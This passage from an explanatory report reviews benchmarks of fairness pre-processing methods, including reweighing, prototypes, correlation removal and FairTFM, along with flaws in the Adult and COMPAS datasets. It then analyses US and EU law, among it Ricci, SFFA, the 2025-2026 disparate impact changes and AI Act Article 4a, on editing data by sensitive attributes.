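| True positive rates | −11.9 | 72.6% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 | 40.0% |

The methods usually made positive decisions more equal between the groups, but the difference in accuracy tended to grow. Testing eight methods in every combination of dataset, model, budget and seed would give 23,040 pairs, so about 9% are missing. Some of these may be failed runs, in which case the averages overstate how well the methods that failed most often performed.

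The prototype method changed the data most. It brought the gaps in positive decisions and true positive rates close to zero at every privacy budget, but it reduced accuracy more than reweighing or the remover did. Its results varied so much between seeds that the graphs omit its confidence intervals. On COMPAS, the encoded data sometimes contained only one of the two labels, so no classifier could be trained on it. However, the benchmark used the method's default settings, and Edwards and Storkey found that it needs careful tuning.

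Reweighing narrowed the parity gap at a moderate loss of accuracy but did little for true positive rates. The disparate impact remover had almost no effect. *Where to Intervene?* attributes this to the benchmark's data preparation, which did not meet the method's requirements. The method relies on rank, but the benchmark coded categories such as occupation as whole numbers, which gives them a meaningless order. The result is therefore a warning against using the library's code without preparing the data for it, and is little evidence of how well the method repairs incomes or test scores.

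To compare the three points of intervention, the study combines accuracy (or a similar measure) U and a gap m into one score, where lower is better:

S = √(0.5 · (1 − U)² + 0.5 · m²)

The comparison uses the best method of each kind for each setting. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%. Post-processing's average advantage over pre-processing was 0.02, which is equivalent to about three points of accuracy for a model with 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap.

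This is fairly good evidence for a lender who controls its own decisions. It is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because they all come from four datasets, one of them simulated. The study also picks the best method in each setting after seeing the test results, which a real user can't do. The post-processing methods had the added advantage of being calibrated on real records, but the ranking stayed the same when they used synthetic ones. However, a data owner who publishes records for unknown vendors can't use post-processing, because the owner never sees the decisions.

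The results also depended on the performance measure. On the Adult dataset, several methods lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, but most of the apparent loss disappeared under the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false positives. The original model had missed many high earners, and the fairness methods made it find more of them.

### Ready-made embeddings and correlation removal

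Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, tested an alternative to fitting an encoder for each dataset. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Given labelled examples from a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. To make such a model fairer, the researchers trained one, called FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables, treating a randomly chosen column in each as the sensitive attribute. They used gradient reversal to train the network to hide whichever attribute was marked as sensitive in the examples. FairTFM needs to be given each person's group in the labelled examples, but not for new applicants.

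On 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, a leading model not designed for fairness had an average accuracy of 77.0% and a parity gap of 12.1 points. With a low weight on hiding the group, FairTFM had an accuracy of 72.9% and a gap of 7.7 points. With the highest weight, its accuracy was 68.8% and its gap was 5.9 points.

Other models can also use FairTFM's internal encodings, or embeddings, as a fair representation. Kenfack and colleagues compared these embeddings with prototypes and correlation removal on income data from Alabama, taking sex, race and age one at a time as the sensitive attribute. They tried 19 settings for each of the two older methods and trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on each method's output. With boosted trees and sex as the sensitive attribute, the embeddings gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than prototypes. Correlation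 removal made the boosted trees much less fair than training on the raw data did, although it worked best with logistic regression.

The reason lies in what correlation removal does. If a is a person's group (0 or 1) and ā its average, the method replaces each feature x with:

x̃ = x − β(a − ā), where β = Cov(x, a) / Var(a)

With two groups, this shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, so that both groups have the same average. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so its average is also the same in both groups. But the groups' distributions can still differ in other ways, and a nonlinear model can use those differences.

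For the 400 loan applicants, let north be 1 and south 0. This value averages 0.75 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, so the method subtracts 0.25 from every value in group 0 and adds 0.25 to every value in group 1. The last column shows the approval scores from a linear regression on the new values.

| Group and region | Original value | New value | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, north | 1 | 0.75 | 60% |
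| Group 0, south | 0 | −0.25 | 20% |
| Group 1, north | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Group 1, south | 0 | 0.25 | 40% |

Both groups have an average score of 50%, as intended. But each combination of group and region now has its own value, so a decision tree can identify everyone's group without error, which it could not do from region alone. Census data also contain many features with only a few values, so this leak probably explains why correlation removal made the boosted trees less fair. Even the linear scores reproduce the 50-point gap if the lender approves everyone who scores above one half.

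Kenfack and colleagues also trained new classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute. Averaged over the three attributes, their AUC was 0.783 on the raw features and 0.542 on the embeddings made with the highest weight on hiding the group. With a much lower weight, the AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805. These results come from different settings, so an owner can't expect both at once. The comparison also covers only one state and three random seeds. FairTFM's inventors ran it, so it is more independent as evidence about the two older methods than about FairTFM.

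### How much depends on tuning and chance

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods reported as best rank first because of the test settings. They started from a benchmark in which Han and colleagues used one group of settings and ranked a kernel penalty called HSIC best of seven methods. When Ganesh and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate and network design on the Adult dataset, other methods did equally well or better. When they compared only each method's best results, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

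LAFTR, one of the seven, generally did poorly except on COMPAS. This may be because the benchmark gave every category its own yes-or-no column, so the encoder had to compress a very wide table. COMPAS has the fewest such columns. LAFTR also did well on Adult with large batches and a high learning rate, settings at which most of the otherwise successful methods failed to train.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison that includes medical data, warns that using the same fixed training settings for every method can bias such comparisons. It searched for the best settings separately for each method and dataset, which took over 10,000 hours on high-end processors.

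The choice of score can have a similar effect. Sohn and colleagues rated methods partly by how wide a range of trade-offs they offer. Reweighing came last because it has no setting to adjust and so offers only one trade-off. The limitation matters to an owner who needs a choice, but reweighing's single result may still be good.

Small datasets also make it hard to tell whether one method is better than another. In Yang and colleagues' tests of logistic regression on German Credit, every accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 people. If these were split evenly between two groups with approval rates of about 70%, the standard error of the parity gap would be about 6.5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two methods could easily be due to chance. Repeating the test on many splits, as Chen and colleagues did, helps, but every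 split still draws on the same 1,000 people.

Individual predictions can also vary between models even when average results are stable. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people who receive different predictions from models with similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 17% for ordinary training and 32% for LAFTR. On COMPAS, it was 93% of defendants even for ordinary training.

### Adult's income threshold

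Most of these comparisons use the Adult dataset, which labels people by whether they earned over $50,000 in 1994. That threshold is not based on any lender's rule or legal standard, and the measured unfairness depends heavily on it. Suppose two groups have normally distributed incomes, with means of $56,000 and $44,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000 in both.

| Threshold | Group 0 above it | Group 1 above it | Gap, points | Ratio |
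|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 96.4% | 88.5% | 7.9 | 0.92 |
| $50,000 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 23.6 | 0.62 |
| $80,000 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 7.9 | 0.31 |

The same incomes pass the 80% test at the lowest threshold and fail it badly at the highest. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the groups' error rates under parity must add up to at least 23.6 percentage points at the middle threshold, but only 7.9 at the other two.

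The income threshold in the Adult dataset is fairly high, so a model that always predicts a low income still scores well on accuracy, and even a damaged encoding can lose little by comparison. This casts doubt on published claims that parity lowers accuracy on Adult by only a few points. The loss could be much larger if the threshold were near the median, where a constant prediction is right only half of the time.

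Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced replacements for Adult in 2021, based on the American Community Survey. Besides income, the tasks include predicting employment, public health insurance, a recent move and a commute of over 20 minutes. Researchers can choose the state and the income threshold, so they can check whether a result holds elsewhere, but two studies of "census income" may use different states or thresholds. *Where to Intervene?* set the threshold at Utah's median of $38,000, while Kenfack and colleagues kept $50,000 for Alabama. The new labels still record facts about people rather than decisions, so they are no better than Adult's as a stand-in for loan approvals.

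### The COMPAS records

Studies that report results "on COMPAS" often use different records and features. The conference version of Calmon and colleagues' paper used 7,214 records, Chen and colleagues used 6,167, and *Where to Intervene?* used 5,050 after removing everyone who was neither Black nor white. Calmon and colleagues left out the COMPAS risk scores, but *Where to Intervene?* kept the risk category as a feature, so its models learn partly from the proprietary tool whose fairness ProPublica had questioned.

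ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the file, as Matias Barenstein reported in 2019. It required two years of records to count someone as not having reoffended within that time, but kept reoffenders whose records covered a shorter period, so the file contains too many reoffenders. Barenstein put the reoffending rate at 45.1% in the file and 36.2% after a correction. At the lower rate, always predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 64% of the time, so a model with an accuracy in the low sixties would do no better.

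The mistake matters most for conclusions that depend on base rates, such as how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity or how many labels the optimised transformation has to change. It has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, which are calculated separately for reoffenders and others. A corrected file would still record arrests rather than crimes.

Small differences between methods on COMPAS are a weak reason to choose one over another, especially when the studies used different versions of the dataset. The evidence that a new classifier can recover race or sex from a supposedly fair representation is more reliable, because it depends on people's recorded race or sex, not on the label.

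## The law on using sensitive attributes to alter data

A method that does well in tests may still be unlawful to use. All the methods need the sensitive attribute A to prepare the data or train the encoder, and some also need it for every new person.

| Method | Needs A in preparation | Needs A for each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, relabelling | Yes | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Yes | Yes |
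| Optimised transformation of features | Yes | Yes |
| Prototypes with separate weights per group | Yes | Yes |
| Normalising flows | Yes | Yes |
| FARE, mutual information penalty | Yes | No |

The last column matters in law because it shows whether a decision can depend directly on someone's group. A lender that trains on reweighed records and then drops the group column applies one rule to everybody, so two northerners with the same record get the same answer. Under the optimised transformation of region, some of group 0's northerners enter the model as southerners, while every northerner in group 1 stays a northerner. An applicant who loses a loan this way can fairly say it would not have happened to someone in the other group. Lawyers disagree much more about using A only in training than about using it in decisions.

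### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. According to National Law Review, disparate treatment requires proof of intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers neutral practices that disproportionately affect a protected group, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Congress added it to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

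In a disparate impact case, an employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm.

The rule that approves only northerners has a 50-point gap. Region is neutral on its face, so a challenge to the rule would be a disparate impact claim, and the lender would have to show why it needs region. If the lender chose region because of who lives there, the claim would be disparate treatment by proxy.

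Disparate impact doctrine gives a data owner a reason to measure the gap between groups and reduce it, but editing records by group to do so may itself be disparate treatment.

### Whether the edit is itself unequal treatment

The leading case is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and that the city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

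That addition is the main legal support for pre-processing. Kroll, Huey and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), read Ricci as a warning against correcting an algorithm's results afterwards, and recommend designing against discrimination from the start. Pauline Kim replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling is narrower than that. New Haven acted against identifiable people who had already earned something, so Kim sees no bar to revising an algorithm for future use. Kim goes further in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that many ways of removing bias take account of race without being disparate treatment, so they need no special justification.

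Other scholars expect courts to treat the same edits as affirmative action. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concluded that the law allowed them in some circumstances. Ho and Xiang were less hopeful in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), because the Supreme Court's university admissions cases had rejected formal, quantitative weights for race, whatever their purpose, and a formula like W(a, y) is a weight of that kind. They suggested relying on government contracting cases, which allow numerical remedies tied to an institution's own past discrimination.

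Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023) strengthened the sceptics' position. The Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, reasoning that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The case concerned the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds public bodies, and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. It does not directly govern a private employer or lender, but lawyers expected it to have a chilling effect on the workplace, according to HR Dive (2026).

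Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded labels are a fair baseline. Editing the data removes an advantage that nobody was entitled to if the labels are biased, but takes approvals from one group to give them to another if the labels are right. An owner who relies on Kim's argument therefore needs evidence from outside the data that the labels are biased, such as a history of redlining by the same lender.

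Kim's point about identifiable people is also weaker for software than for exams. New applicants have no earlier result to lose, but a lawyer who obtains both the original and the edited data can train a model on each and list the people whom only the model trained on the original data would have approved. A court might still decide that nobody has a right to that model's decision. Neither Ricci nor Students for Fair Admissions involved a training set, so both sides are arguing by analogy.

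### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order's stated reason is that such liability all but forces businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing. It directed agencies to give enforcement low priority and review pending cases, and the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, replied that the order is based on a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

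*EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), from Bloomberg Law, reports that the employment regulator then told staff in an internal memo to close, by 30 September 2025, nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. Workers would receive letters allowing them to sue on their own within 90 days.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. In the office's view, unequal results can be evidence of intentional discrimination but cannot create liability by themselves. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Ricci had left the constitutional question open. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that Justice Scalia predicted at the time that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection"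 would come sooner or later.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Title VII still contains the 1991 provisions, and workers can still sue under them. Lawyers and scholars quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider Griggs.

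Two changes to EEOC guidance affect data editing more directly. In mid-2026 the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which described when an employer could use race or sex to correct an imbalance. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence. The agency also plans to withdraw the guidelines behind the 80% ratio, and the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review.

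Credit regulations have already changed. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, objects that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under that Act in 2015.

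Disparate treatment remains unlawful in lending. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) confirms that this includes using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic. Special purpose credit programmes, which allow a lender to serve a group with particular needs, could have given lenders a way to favour disadvantaged applicants openly. However, the CFPB no longer allows lenders to define that group by race, colour, national origin or sex.

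So a US data owner now faces less risk from federal agencies for leaving a gap between groups alone, and more risk for closing it with a group-based edit. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. An employer who relied on the opinion and stopped checking results could still lose a private lawsuit.

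### What the states still require

The federal opinion does not remove disparate impact claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The compliance writer Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states that still recognise these claims in lending.

Massachusetts has applied the doctrine to an algorithm. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. College played much the same role as region does among the 400 loan applicants. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating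 in hiring, and specifically from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

States may also preserve the data that these methods need. The EEOC has proposed ending its requirements for employers to report and keep demographic data. The law firm Littler reports that Colorado's reporting law requires employers to keep using the federal format as it stood on 1 March 2026. Without demographic data, an employer could not calculate weights or measure the gap afterwards.

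### Bias and sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats bias partly as a defect in data. It imposes duties on those who develop high-risk systems (providers) and those who use them (deployers). High-risk systems include most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 10, a provider must examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act does not specify which definition of fairness to use, such as parity or equalised odds.

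To look for racial bias, a provider needs to know people's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An owner who reweighs records by sex needs an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data, while one who does so by race also needs an exemption from the prohibition.

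The AI Act supplies an exemption, which the EU rewrote in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 4a allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
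- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The earlier exemption in Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The extension allows them to correct bias but does not require them to. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such use of sensitive data should be clearly limited to cases where the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text requires strict necessity and names the kinds of harm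 that count, but leaves providers to judge how likely that harm is.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, so a provider can already use data on race to prepare for the duties on high-risk systems, which apply later. The Omnibus moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

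Article 4a is an exemption from data protection law and does not make it lawful to treat people differently by race or sex. In Test-Achats (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended the use of sex in setting individual insurance premiums, even where sex predicted costs accurately. In Kalanke (1995), the court rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority for jobs. An owner may therefore be allowed to hold the group column and still break equality law by how it uses it.

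### Reweighing under both systems

Reweighing is probably the easiest group-based edit to defend in the United States. It uses A before anyone applies, changes nobody's record, and produces a model that does not take A as an input. This fits both Ricci's remark about designing a test and Kim's argument. But the weights explicitly depend on group membership, so a court that follows Ho and Xiang's reading of the admissions cases could object to them.

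The legal value of altering data depends on how it affects the model's decisions. For the 400 applicants, reweighing changes none of the decisions of a model that uses only region. No applicant could show that the weights had caused a denial, but the approval ratio is still 0.33, so the lender would be just as exposed to a disparate impact claim under state law. Edits that narrow the gap between groups, as Kamiran and Calders's did on census records, will also change some individual outcomes.

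A US lender might not have data on the sensitive attribute, because the CFPB's rules restrict what lenders may ask about protected characteristics, with exceptions such as monitoring. The lender could estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates would affect the weights.

The weights can disclose A. Among the loan applicants, an approval with a weight of 0.83 always belongs to group 0, and one with a weight of 1.25 always belongs to group 1. For refusals, 0.83 means group 1 and 1.25 means group 0. A vendor who receives the labels and weights can therefore work out everyone's group. If the groups are racial, handing over the weighted file seems to break the EU condition that no other party gains access to the sensitive data. A provider that does the reweighing and training itself avoids this problem, and can delete the group column afterwards.

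The condition about synthetic data may also cause difficulty. *Where to Intervene?* reported fairly stable improvements from reweighing privacy-protected synthetic records, so a regulator could ask why a provider needs real records. But the generator has to learn from real records that include each person's group, so somebody must process the sensitive data first.

### The optimised transformation at decision time

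Editing each new applicant's features according to their group is much harder to defend. In the US, a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Moving an applicant's test score into another band because of race comes very close to what the amendment prohibits. The disparate impact remover has the same problem when it repairs test scores. It is less clear whether the amendment covers other features, such as years of experience.

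For a lender, the legal problem is ordinary disparate treatment, because a northerner in group 0 runs a risk that a northerner in group 1 does not. This is true even though the table of probabilities serves to reduce a gap and the distortion limit protects individuals. Feature edits were the more reliable way to narrow the gap in decisions, so the problem affects the version of the method that works best.

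EU data protection law has become slightly more favourable to this design. A lender that collects applicants' race is usually a deployer, and the old exemption did not cover deployers. Under Article 4a, the lender might argue that each edit is a correction, and it could delete the applicant's race as soon as the edit is done. It would still have to show that continual collection is strictly necessary, even though other methods need race only in training. Its best evidence would be that barring the use of race for new applicants can increase error. Even then, equality law would remain an obstacle, because the edit treats applicants differently by race.

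The false records create a separate problem for high-risk systems, whose data must be free of errors as far as possible. A provider that changes a young defendant's age, or deletes a reoffence that took place, must explain how the altered data meets this requirement. A random edit is much harder to reconcile with it than the correction of a label that evidence shows to be wrong.

### An encoder that never receives the attribute

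With FARE, the owner uses the sensitive attribute A only for training and certification, so at decision time everyone's data passes through the same tree. This gives the owner a better defence against a claim of disparate treatment than the optimised transformation does. Unlike reweighing, it also doesn't give the vendor a file that reveals each person's group.

The tree is still meant to reduce differences between groups, and a challenger could cite its training objective as evidence of intent. Keeping A out of the encoder's inputs also doesn't stop the encoder from relying on proxies. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied models that use sex in training but not in decisions. In simulated hiring records, such a model learned to favour long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women,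 so it helped long-haired men and harmed short-haired women. A challenger could claim that an encoder that picks out features in this way discriminates by proxy, so it helps that an auditor can read FARE's tree and ask how each split relates to the decision.

The design suits Article 4a because the lender never needs to learn an applicant's race. But deletion conflicts with keeping the certificate up to date, because an owner who deletes the group column has to collect the data again for each new certificate. The exemption also covers providers and deployers of AI systems and models. A data owner who trains an encoder can probably claim to be one, but a body that only edits and publishes a dataset may not qualify.

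In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can be special category data. A vendor might therefore be processing data about race without knowing it if a classifier can recover race from a representation, as Elazar and Goldberg's attacking classifiers partly did with tweets. The court has not applied this reasoning to learned representations.

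One documented commercial system also kept the group out of its decisions, but without altering the training data. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined pymetrics, a company that used machine learning to recommend job candidates to employers. The company tested its models for adverse impact, using the 80% ratio, before clients used them. The study included an audit by outside researchers, and pymetrics staff were among its co-authors.
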